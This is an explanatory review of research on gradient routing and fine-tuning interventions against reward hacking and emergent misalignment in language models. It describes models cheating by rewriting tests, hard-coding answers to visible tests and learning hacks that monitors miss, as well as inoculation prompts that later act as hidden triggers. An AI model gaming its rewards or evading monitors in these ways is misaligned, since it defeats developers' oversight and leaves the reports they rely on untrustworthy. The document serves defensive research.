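A commenter on a LessWrong post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning after training or work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied that the same question applies to data filtering, and argued that both methods would remain useful. If a user gave a model large amounts of virology text, the developer of a closed model could monitor that text and step in before the model produced dangerous instructions. The user would also need more computation than if the model already knew the subject.

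That reply applies to knowledge that arrives in the prompt of a system the developer runs. Nobody can monitor the prompts of a model whose weights are public. If a model could reason its way to the answer from the ordinary biology in its core, the prompt would contain no suspicious text, although the developer of a closed model could still monitor the reasoning and the answer.

The protection gained by removing a module depends on how hard it is for the model to work out the missing knowledge from what it kept. Next-token loss cannot measure that difficulty. A direct test would give models with and without the module the same hazardous problems, with ample time to reason and access to reference material, and compare how often each succeeds.

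## Gradient routing against reward hacking

GRAM and REX sort existing text, much of which a developer can label before training starts. In reinforcement learning, a monitor has to label the model's attempts as they appear, and if it always misses the same kind of cheating, the model can learn to cheat that way. In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues adapted gradient routing to this problem in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), leaves the reward for cheating in place but uses the monitor to decide which weights learn from it. GRAFT's reinforcement learning experiments used language models with up to 8 billion weights, compared with about 273,000 in the gridworld agent of Cloud and colleagues.

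### What each answer trains

GRAFT freezes a trained language model and adds two equal-sized groups of new neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to every feedforward layer. Neither adapter affects the output at first. In the 8-billion-weight model, they add about 0.7% to the number of weights.

Both adapters are on while the model attempts its tasks. If the monitor flags an attempt, only the forget adapter learns from it, with the gradient doubled. Otherwise, both adapters learn. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

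The retain adapter also has to work alone, so GRAFT trains it on some attempts made with the forget adapter off. These anchor updates ideally come from a separate environment that resembles the main one but offers no way to cheat.

One test environment consists of simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer gets a reward of 1. On questions about colour, each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" adds 0.1, which simulates a flaw in the reward. The monitor flags the last three words but never "indeed".

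The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model answers the same prompt several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses many answers per prompt because an advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others.

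The table shows a constructed group of four answers and leaves out the division. The last two columns multiply GRAFT's advantage by 0, 1 or 2, depending on the adapter and the monitor's verdict.

| Answer | Reward | Usual advantage | Advantage with a penalty of 2 for flagged answers | GRAFT, retain adapter | GRAFT, forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
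| A banana is green. | 0 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the penalty, "indeed" earns the most reward because the monitor misses it. Under GRAFT, "actually" and "indeed" still earn the same reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to "indeed".

The doubling keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty on "actually". Without the doubling, "actually" would train one adapter at a strength of 0.4 while "indeed" trained two, so "indeed" would become common faster.

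GRAFT also compares answers against the average reward of the unflagged answers only. Flagged answers tend to have high rewards, since training would not reinforce them otherwise. If they counted towards the average, most of the answers left for the retain adapter would fall below it. In the example, the usual advantages of the three unflagged answers add up to −0.3. Ward and colleagues found that this imbalance hurt the model once the forget adapter was off. Excluding flagged answers lowers the average from 0.8 to 0.7 here, and the advantages of the unflagged answers then add up to zero.

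However, the retain adapter still receives 0.4 for "indeed" and only 0.3 for the plain answer. The update rule itself does not stop it from learning a hack that the monitor misses.

### How Adam cancels a mask

Adam, the usual optimizer, would partly undo this arrangement because it divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. If every gradient is multiplied by a constant, the constant cancels and the step doesn't change. Kingma and Ba (2014) counted this as an advantage in their paper *Adam*.

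Suppose the monitor flags half of the answers, and each answer would give a weight in either adapter a gradient of 1. After routing, the average gradient is 0.5 for the retain weight and 1.5 for the forget weight. Adam divides 0.5 by about 0.5 and 1.5 by about 1.5, so both weights take a step of the same size despite the difference in their gradients. Flagged answers still don't influence the direction in which the retain weight moves.

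GRAFT estimates the size from the gradients as they would have been without routing. In the example, that size is 1 for both weights, so the steps are 0.5 and 1.5 as intended.

Adam can also change the direction of an edited update. Suppose a developer wants the sum of two weights to stay fixed and edits their gradient to (2, −2). If Adam divides the first number by 1 and the second by 4, the step becomes proportional to (2, −0.5) and the sum changes. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) acknowledges that, for this reason, its constraint on gradients holds only approximately. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) compares correcting the gradient before Adam with correcting the weight change afterwards, and warns that a gradient can pass a check that the resulting weight change would fail.

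### Cheating at an arithmetic game

The main experiment used an environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model has to combine a list of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, given 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, it can answer 44 + 19 + 35. It receives one file for the solution and another containing the test, and it returns both. The reward depends on whether the returned solution passes the returned test, so the model can earn it by editing the test.

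Khalifa and colleagues found that six of the eight models they tried did not learn to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. They then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 1.2% of which involved cheating. When one of the six, Qwen3-8B, went through reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning, its rate of cheating peaked at between 80% and 90%.

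In their own tests on another of these models, a reward penalty held cheating below 20% while honest performance kept improving. Every hack in this environment requires a forbidden file edit, so comparing the files is enough to catch them all.

Ward and colleagues made the monitor much weaker. They repeated the fine-tuning with Qwen3-8B, which then cheated on 4.7% of attempts, and used the result as their base model. It could cheat in three main ways:

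- It could replace the test with one that always passes.
- It could delete the check that each number appears exactly once.
- It could change the numbers or the target to make an easier problem.

The monitor caught every replaced test and nothing else. Anchor updates came from medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode.

With no intervention, the model replaced the test on most attempts. Training collapsed in two of the three runs, and honest performance fell far below the base model's. With a reward penalty, the model never replaced the test but deleted the check on about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

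A developer who relied on the monitor would see no cheating in the penalized model. Ward and colleagues simulated a developer who chooses between finished models using only the visible reward and the rate of flagged cheating. With the GRAFT models excluded, this developer would have chosen a penalized model that actually cheated on 28% of attempts.

With both adapters on, the GRAFT model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced cheating of every kind to an average of 1.6% over eight runs, below the base model's rate. The two kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common, even before the deletion.

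The deletion doesn't explain this by itself, because the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts when both adapters had learned from every attempt before the researchers deleted one. The anchor updates don't explain it either, because training on the LeetCode problems alone taught no cheating but improved performance on the arithmetic game only slightly.

The researchers measured honest performance on a version of the game in which cheating was impossible. They describe GRAFT's gain over the base model as roughly 16 percentage points, but their detailed results give solve rates of 79.2% for GRAFT and 60.2% for the base model, a gain of 19 points. They don't explain the discrepancy. On either figure, GRAFT did about as well as the best alternatives.

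Two other methods encourage cheating during training and remove the encouragement afterwards. Inoculation prompting uses an instruction, and preventative steering adds a vector to the activations. With either method, the trained model cheated more and solved fewer problems than with GRAFT.

That advantage shrank in a version of the game where half of the prompts included a notice that edits to the test would not count, and cheating on those prompts earned no reward. The model could keep learning the honest task on them even if it always cheated on the others. It then solved about the same share of problems with every method, and cheated as little with inoculation prompting as with GRAFT. Inoculation prompting also needs no monitor during training, although the researchers used one beforehand to choose candidate prompts.

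Ward and colleagues did not test early stopping, which nearly matched gradient routing in the gridworld. Early stopping would need a trustworthy measure of honest performance during training, and in this setting the developer has only the flawed reward and the monitor.

### Cheating carried over to other tasks

The forget adapter learned more than how to replace one particular test. Ward and colleagues tested the trained models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, in the same two-file format. On HumanEval they measured the share of problems solved, and on LeetCode the average share of tests passed, using tests hidden from the model.

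| Model | HumanEval, cheated | HumanEval, problems solved | LeetCode, cheated | LeetCode, hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 8.7% | 67.0% | 39.6% | 27.2% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |

On LeetCode, the model with both adapters most often cheated by writing a program that returned stored answers to the visible tests. It could not have practised this in the arithmetic game, where each problem stands alone and has no further tests. Khalifa and colleagues had seen models shift in a similar way, from overriding tests in the game to storing answers on HumanEval. They concluded that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward.

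Encouragingly, deleting GRAFT's forget adapter also removed a hack that the monitor had never seen. But the model acts with both adapters on throughout training, and during that time it is more inclined to cheat than it was before training. If it can cause damage then, for example by attacking the system that grades it, deleting the adapter later won't undo it.

The carry-over also depended on the prompt format. The researchers tried five versions that looked less like the arithmetic game. Stored answers remained common in one, where the model could read the tests but not edit them. In the other four, cheating stayed within about 2 percentage points of the base model's rate even with both adapters on, and deleting the forget adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

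A model trained only on LeetCode problems did better than GRAFT on both sets. It solved 75.1% of the HumanEval problems, passed an average of 46.4% of the hidden LeetCode tests, and cheated no more than the base model. It had an advantage on LeetCode because it had trained on those problems.

### Six small environments

The banana question comes from one of six environments that Ward and colleagues built for SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million weights. The others involve repeating a phrase, adding numbers, sorting a list, answering questions about cities, and answering questions in the style of a given persona. In the sorting task, the model can earn part of the reward by copying the list unsorted, and the monitor misses the copy if commas separate the numbers. About half of the prompts in each environment offer no way to cheat.

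Penalties again taught the model to cheat almost entirely in ways the monitor missed, as did filtering, which discards flagged answers. The GRAFT models also learned to cheat, but they didn't learn to avoid the ways the monitor could detect. With the forget adapter deleted, they cheated less than the models from any other method. They did better at the intended task than the original model, but often worse than the penalized models.

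Part of that loss may come from how GRAFT treats unflagged answers. An honest answer trains both adapters, so some of the useful skill can form in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed.

Anchor updates mattered much more here than in Countdown-Code. Without them, GRAFT's task performance fell to nearly zero in two environments and below the original model's in a third. In Countdown-Code, the model trained without anchors had a solve rate of 77.8% and cheated on 0.4% of attempts, about the same as with anchors. The researchers suspect that longer training would make anchors necessary there too.

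Suitable anchor tasks were hard to find for such a small model, so Ward and colleagues used the same environments with the forget adapter off and a penalty on flagged answers. The monitor therefore did affect the reward on a fifth of the answers. They also tried a version whose anchors were the prompts that offered no way to cheat, which keeps the monitor from affecting the reward. GRAFT again ended with no cheating, but those prompts alone might explain its progress on the task.

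GRAFT often reduced cheating substantially even when the monitor flagged only a random tenth of the detectable hacks. There was less cheating with GRAFT than with penalties at every detection rate tested.

The kind of hack the monitor caught could matter more than the number it caught. In the addition task, the monitor flagged answers containing "indeed" and missed those that used only the other three words. When the researchers swapped the two groups, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. A similar swap in the city and persona tasks did little harm, which they attribute to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the cheating. The share that matters can't simply be the one at the start of training, because in the banana environment the monitor initially caught only about a fifth of the cheating answers and GRAFT still worked.

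GRAFT failed in a different way when the researchers removed a formatting instruction from the sorting task. The instruction had appeared only on prompts where copying earned nothing. Without it, the model didn't distinguish between the two kinds of prompt and copied the list every time. It never produced a sorted list, so there was no honest behaviour to reinforce. Routing couldn't help because it leaves the reward unchanged. A penalty did slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more of the prompts.

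Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and monitors for which penalties fail, so their experiments don't show how common this failure is. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that penalties from realistic monitors often failed even in environments not designed to make them fail, and that simulated monitors with random errors did better.

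A developer could use some monitors to set penalties and others to control routing. The choice depends on whether the risk of teaching the model to evade a monitor outweighs the better task performance that penalties often give.

### Learning from another model's cheating

Ward and colleagues also tested routing on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The training data were records of more capable models working through multi-step programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating. The researchers labelled a random fifth of these, or 10% of all the data, so about 44% of the unlabelled records also contained cheating.

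Labelled records trained only the forget adapter, and most unlabelled records trained both adapters. A random 1% of the unlabelled records served as anchors, although some of these also contained cheating. Cheating in the anchors is less dangerous here than in reinforcement learning, where an anchor could reinforce it and make it more common in later attempts.

The researchers then gave each model 99 new tasks with flaws in their grading and a prompt telling it to exploit such flaws instead of doing the work. A separate language model judged whether it had cheated. The GRAFT model cheated on none of the tasks. The original model cheated on about 30%, as did a model trained only on the honest records that a perfect filter would have kept. A model whose two adapters had both learned from all the data cheated on about 80% after the researchers deleted one adapter. The GRAFT model also solved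 about as many tasks honestly as the model trained only on honest records.

Each figure comes from a single training run and one attempt per task. Even for that one model, finding no cheating in 99 tasks is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3%.

GRAFT surprisingly did better than perfect filtering, which can only keep new cheating out. The co-adaptation that Ghosal and colleagues described may explain this, though the experiment did not test it. With both adapters on, the forget adapter pushes the model towards cheating, so the retain adapter may learn to push the other way on honest records. Deleting the forget adapter would then leave the model less likely to cheat than the original.

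The results without the prompt to cheat provide little evidence about GRAFT. Nearly every method had a reward hacking rate below about 5%, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Ward and colleagues also point out that it isn't always desirable for a model to ignore an instruction to look for exploits. A developer might want it to search for flaws in a grading system so that people can repair them.

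### Why the missed hacks might stay out

In the banana example, "indeed" trains the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues propose three reasons why the adapter may nevertheless fail to learn it.

One is that detected cheating can keep a model from exploring other hacks. A model that already earns its reward by replacing the test gains little from finding another trick. A new hack that always works would add 40 percentage points for a model that earns the reward on 60% of problems, but only 5 if replacing the test had already raised that figure to 95%. This fits Countdown-Code, where the undetected hacks never spread.

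Preemption should work only if the detected hack earns about as much reward as the others. If "indeed" earned a bonus of 0.5 and "actually" still earned 0.1, the model would probably switch to "indeed". Preemption also can't explain the fine-tuning experiment, where the data were fixed, or the small environments where the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training.

The second proposed mechanism is inoculation. If training on "actually" also makes the forget adapter raise the probability of "indeed", each further example of "indeed" changes the model less. In the simplest case, the update is proportional to 1 minus the answer's current probability, so an answer with a probability of 0.9 produces a ninth of the update it would at 0.1.

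That is a clear benefit when the training data is fixed. But in reinforcement learning, a model that gives an answer a probability of 0.9 also writes it nine times as often as it would at 0.1, so the total effect on the retain adapter could be just as large.

The third possibility is absorption, in which undetected hacks would mainly train the forget adapter, as unlabelled Spanish mainly changed the forget weights in SGTM. Ward and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in exploratory runs in small environments, but gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the two adapters.

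The fine-tuning experiment offers some indirect support. It compared GRAFT with inoculation adapters, a method that trains the forget adapter on the labelled cheating first, then freezes it while the retain adapter learns from the rest. The frozen adapter can inoculate but can't absorb anything further. GRAFT performed better, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter is not the whole explanation, though this comparison also rests on one run of each method.

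The reason matters for anyone deciding whether to rely on GRAFT. Preemption would fail against an undetected hack that earns more reward than the detected ones. Inoculation and absorption would fail if the undetected hack had too little in common with the detected ones, which may be what happened when the researchers swapped the words in the addition task.

### Routing without a monitor

Another researcher tried to do without labels on the model's attempts, using Qwen3-4B and programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the tests. The researcher started with a small set of paired solutions, one honest and one cheating, and took the average difference between the activations they produced as a "hacking direction". The researcher hoped to route each attempt according to how closely it matched that direction.

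At first, this reduced cheating from 32% to zero, but so did routing with a direction made from text about vampires and werewolves. To save time, the researcher had inserted cheating solutions written by another model into the training data, and almost any meaningful direction could separate those from the model's own writing. When the model produced all of its own attempts, none of the directions identified cheating accurately enough to use for routing.

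The researcher then dropped routing and used the hacking direction only to set the starting weights of two LoRA adapters, one pointing towards cheating and the other away from it. Both adapters learned from every attempt. Deleting the adapter that started out pointing towards cheating reduced the cheating rate from 52.9% to 19.5%. The remaining model solved 17.2% of the problems.

A control experiment weakens this result. With the two starting directions reversed, the final model cheated on 22% of problems and solved 15%, nearly the same rates as without the reversal. Much of the reduction in cheating might therefore have come from deleting half of what the model had learned, regardless of which half.

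LoRA may also have been a poor choice. In GRAFT, Ward and colleagues found that it separated honest and cheating behaviour less well than extra neurons did. Two LoRA adapters on the same layer add to one weight matrix, giving W + Δ1 + Δ2. If Δ1 and Δ2 could be any matrices, they would have the same gradient, so every unflagged attempt would change them identically. Real LoRA adapters are more restricted, but a weaker version of this effect could still make them learn similar things. Extra neurons avoid this because each group computes its own activations. Roland and colleagues had found little difference between the two designs in GRAM, where most of the labels were correct and came with the data.

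In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed that the main directions in which the weights move change much more in training runs that lead to cheating than in clean ones. Their method alters each gradient to keep it within a set of directions taken from a clean reference. On mathematical problems, it delayed cheating and preserved more of the model's performance. Unlike GRAFT, it does not divide the model into parts, so the developer has no separate part to delete if the model eventually learns to cheat.

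## Changing what fine-tuning generalizes to

GRAFT's forget adapter learned to cheat at an arithmetic game and also cheated on programming problems. Fine-tuning can spread bad behaviour much further. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this spread from narrow training data to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

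A model can fit such data by learning the narrow habit of writing flawed code or by becoming the sort of assistant that would deceive its users. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, call these narrow and broad learning. Both lower the training loss, so the loss alone does not determine which one the model learns.

Developers have tried to influence what fine-tuning generalizes to by editing the gradient or by changing the forward pass during training. In the second approach, the developer adds something to the model or removes something from it, uses ordinary backpropagation to compute the exact gradient for the changed model, and undoes the change before deployment. The gradient is altered only in the sense that the deployed model would have had a different gradient on the same example.

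### Projecting the task gradient

Gradient projection uses two gradients at each training step. One comes from the task, and the other from a separate set of alignment data, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. If g is the task gradient and a is the alignment gradient, the projected gradient is

g′ = g − (g·a / ‖a‖²)·a

This removes the part of g that lies along a. For example, if g = (4, −3) and a = (1, 2), then g·a = −2 and ‖a‖² = 5, so g′ = (4.4, −2.2). With a step size of 0.01, following g would lower the task loss by about 0.25 but raise the alignment loss by about 0.02. Following g′ would lower the task loss by about 0.24 and, to a first approximation, leave the alignment loss unchanged.

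In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed this for companies that fine-tune a model on their customers' data. Their method projects only when g·a is negative, meaning the two gradients conflict, and then adds the alignment gradient to the update. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, an open model, to classify sentiment, using 1,000 examples of which 5% to 25% were harmful requests with harmful answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to an average of 49.4% of harmful test prompts. With SafeGrad, it did so for 4.0%, and its sentiment accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

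The small loss of task progress makes sense because the two gradients conflicted only slightly. Their cosine was −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Projection removes a share of the task progress equal to the square of the cosine, which is under 3% in both cases.

Mixing the same alignment examples into the training data worked about as well as SafeGrad when 5% of the data was harmful, but at 25% the share of unsafe answers with mixing rose to 37.5%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, because SafeGrad also uses a different alignment loss, a KL penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities on the alignment data move away from the original model's.

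In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested projection and the KL penalty separately, along with five other methods: training on a mixture of task and alignment data, penalizing changes in the model's internal representations of the alignment data, DPO (which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers), and two ways of restricting LoRA updates to particular directions.

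The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. The aim was a model that gave bad advice about medicine but behaved well everywhere else, which makes a clean test of narrow learning. About 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers served as alignment data. Learning the medical task consistently traded off against keeping general alignment, and the KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of the two. Mixing in the alignment data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving those examples more weight improved alignment but worsened performance on the medical task.

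In the second experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, so the assistant always agreed. The model got better at mathematics but also started agreeing with wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine. The alignment data showed an assistant correcting false claims about capitals. Projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and resistance to agreeing with wrong answers, although the results varied widely over six runs.

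The alignment data had to resemble the behaviour at risk. Only corrections of wrong divisors stopped the model from agreeing with them. The projection formula has the same limit, since it can protect only what shows up in a.

### How an orthogonal step can drift

Fine-tuning can move a model in directions that matter for alignment even if the task gradient initially avoids them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this happens under certain conditions on the curvature of the loss.

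An example with two weights, x and y, shows how fine-tuning can damage alignment even when its first step does not. Let both weights start at 0, let the alignment loss be ½y², and let the task loss be −x − xy. The task gradient is (−1 − y, −x), which is (−1, 0) at the start, so the first step moves only x. Once x is positive, the second component is negative and y begins to rise. After a short training time t, x is about t, y is about ½t², and the alignment loss is about t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the alignment loss by about 16, which is the fourth-power growth that Springer and colleagues derived.

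They conclude that projection methods deal only with the start of training. The argument applies most strongly to methods that choose the sensitive directions once, before training, because those directions can change as the weights do. It applies less to methods that recompute the alignment gradient at every step. With such a method, y in the example would rise slightly, the alignment gradient would then point along y, and projection would stop the rise. SafeGrad depends on a little drift, because the gradient of its KL penalty is zero while the model is identical to the original, which leaves nothing to project against.

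### Supplying the trait so that the weights need not learn it

The forward-pass methods mostly rest on an idea that sounds perverse. They give the model the unwanted trait during training.

Weights trained alongside a temporary part learn only what that part does not supply, and developers can use this co-adaptation to limit how much of a trait the model learns. Suppose the strength of the trait in the model's output is b + s, where b is a trainable weight that starts at 0 and s is the developer's temporary addition. The target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. With s = 0.9, the gradient for b starts at −0.1 instead of −1, and b stops at 0.1 instead of 1. A useful skill in the same data still gets its full gradient, provided that s does not supply that skill too. If s is too large, say 1.3, b settles at −0.3, and once s is removed, the deployed model shows less of the trait than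 it did before training.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, applied the idea with LoRA adapters that they called security vectors. They trained an adapter on 100 harmful answers, then alternated between training the model and training the adapter further, so that it would keep working as the model's weights changed. During fine-tuning, they kept the adapter active but frozen in every forward pass, so only the model's own weights changed. Afterwards they switched the adapter off.

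Their model, Llama-2-7B-chat, initially refused all the harmful test requests. After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, an average of 55% of its answers to those requests received the worst possible harmfulness score. With the security vector, the figure stayed at 0%. When the researchers combined the harmful examples with invented personal profiles, the model learned all the profiles with the vector and 97% of them without it. With the vector, its score on school mathematics fell from 22.2% to 19.9%, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 19.0%, so the vector did not cause the drop.

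Another of their datasets had no openly harmful content. Its ten examples taught the model to be an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and after ordinary fine-tuning on them, its responses to 60% of requests received the worst harmfulness score. With the security vector, the model adopted the agent's name but still refused harmful requests.

Protection weakened when fine-tuning used a learning rate five times higher than the one used to make the vector. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model's weights had moved too far for the adapter to remain effective. A new vector made at the higher rate restored the protection, which fits that explanation.

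### Persona vectors and what else they move

Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, supplies the trait as a fixed vector. The "persona vector" for sycophancy, for instance, is the model's average activation in sycophantic answers minus its average activation in non-sycophantic ones. The developer adds a multiple c of this vector v to the residual stream activation h during training, so that h becomes h + c·v, but does not add it at deployment.

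Chen and Arditi's follow-up tested this on an ordinary task, teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. To the model, a new fact looks much like an invented one, so training on many of them could make it more likely to make up facts. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also increased hallucination. Preventative steering strong enough to bring hallucination back to its original level left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector after training, the more familiar way to steer a model, reduced hallucination by the same amount but left accuracy at 37% and damaged general knowledge.

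They also steered during training on harmless medical data. Sycophancy and hallucination, which the original model showed to some degree, dropped to about zero, while scores on the MMLU exam hardly changed. The small model above would predict this drop when s supplies more of a trait than fitting the data requires.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in a later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. The table shows results for the models trained on hallucination data at the strongest setting, c = 3. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, that succeeded against the model.

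| Model | Hallucination, steered | Harmful requests, not steered | Harmful requests, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The vector for hallucination had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. Most of the effect on refusals appeared at settings of 1.25 or below, where hallucination was still above 96%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably weakened refusals, since Llama complied with only 8% of the same requests after fine-tuning on sycophancy data. If the vector includes a general tendency to comply, supplying it would have removed the need for the weights to learn that tendency too.

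This side effect happened to be good, but others were not. Steering against sycophancy cut the trait in Llama to 27.9%, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe prompts on another test rose from 42% to 59%, although HarmBench results did not change. None of these increases could be detected from MMLU scores or the coherence of the answers. Each figure comes from a single run.

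Tang and colleagues added their vectors at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi's follow-up added them at every layer. This may partly explain why the traits were harder to suppress in the audit. The trait was also much more pervasive in the data than it would be in a list of new facts.

### Taking a concept away

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), published by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, does the opposite of steering. It removes the unwanted concept during training so that the model cannot use it to fit the data. The developer compares the model's activations before and after a first round of fine-tuning and looks for the main directions in which they differ. A person or another language model reads the texts that most strongly activate each direction and picks out the ones that represent the unwanted concept. Fine-tuning then starts again with those directions removed from the residual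 stream at a few layers:

h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the chosen directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If h is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (0, 1), the later layers receive (3, 0). In the backward pass, the same operation turns a gradient of (2, 5) into (2, 0). A stop-gradient on the second number of h would block the same part of the gradient but leave the 4 in place for later layers to use. After training, the developer stops removing the directions.

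Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared CAFT with several other methods on nine tasks, each combining a trait to learn with a trait to avoid. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave better trade-offs between learning the first and avoiding the second. But their version of CAFT took its directions from an adapter trained on the unwanted trait, and it removed nothing at layers where the language model identified no relevant direction. A poor choice of directions could explain some of CAFT's weaker results.

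### Inoculation prompts and the prompts that undo them

Inoculation prompting supplies the trait through an instruction used only in training, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Bad behaviour is less surprising after such an instruction, so the loss is smaller and training changes the weights less. The method needs no access to activations and no change to the training code. In Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, it reduced the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90%, according to figures Riché and colleagues cite. In the arithmetic game, however, both inoculation prompting and preventative steering left more cheating than GRAFT did.

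The instruction also lets the model fit the data by learning to misbehave whenever a prompt resembles it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The resulting models misbehaved when given that instruction again, as expected from a request for malice, but they also gave misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Such prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

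In a second experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, among about 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the inoculated model almost never gave that name when there was no system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, it did so nearly 100% of the time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back in some runs, and so did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a differently worded inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under prompts very close to it.

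These experiments mostly trained models on text they had not written. To come closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions and then trained it on them. The inoculation prompt brought back misalignment in about 12% of answers, compared with about 22% when another model had written the training data. Innocent prompts no longer brought it back. In a similar experiment, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help.

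Other remedies also leave hidden triggers. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mix of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the training data.

A developer can't test every prompt, so it would help to know which ones are likely to trigger misalignment. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The models with 7 billion weights gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. For a range of other prompts, they measured how closely the model's activations just before it answered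 resembled its average activations on the training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misalignment was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. In models with 14 billion weights, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51.

The gap was wider for a harmless trait, writing in capital letters, where the correlation with activations was at least 0.90 at both sizes and similarity of wording had a weak negative correlation. These are only correlations, and Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where the activations predicted best. Still, a developer who kept the training examples could use the measurement to decide which prompts to test first.

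### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues first train a LoRA on data that show only the trait. They freeze this inoculation adapter, use it to supply the trait while a second LoRA learns the real task, and then discard it. The method resembles security vectors, except that a new adapter learns the task and the model's original weights never change. Because the inoculation adapter is gone at deployment, no prompt can recreate the condition under which the model was trained.

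An adapter can also supply a trait that no instruction would produce. In one task, the aim was for Llama 3.1 70B to learn to answer in French, without learning a cipher, from 50,000 French answers encoded with that cipher. The cipher moved the first letter of each word forward 7 places in the alphabet, the second 8 places, and so on, so that "bon" became "iww". Inoculation prompting failed to prevent the model from learning the cipher because the model could not use it on request. With an adapter trained beforehand to use the cipher, the model learned to speak French without reliably acquiring the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word during the task. Inoculation prompting also failed in a task involving hate speech, which the model in that task refused to produce when instructed, but the adapter succeeded.

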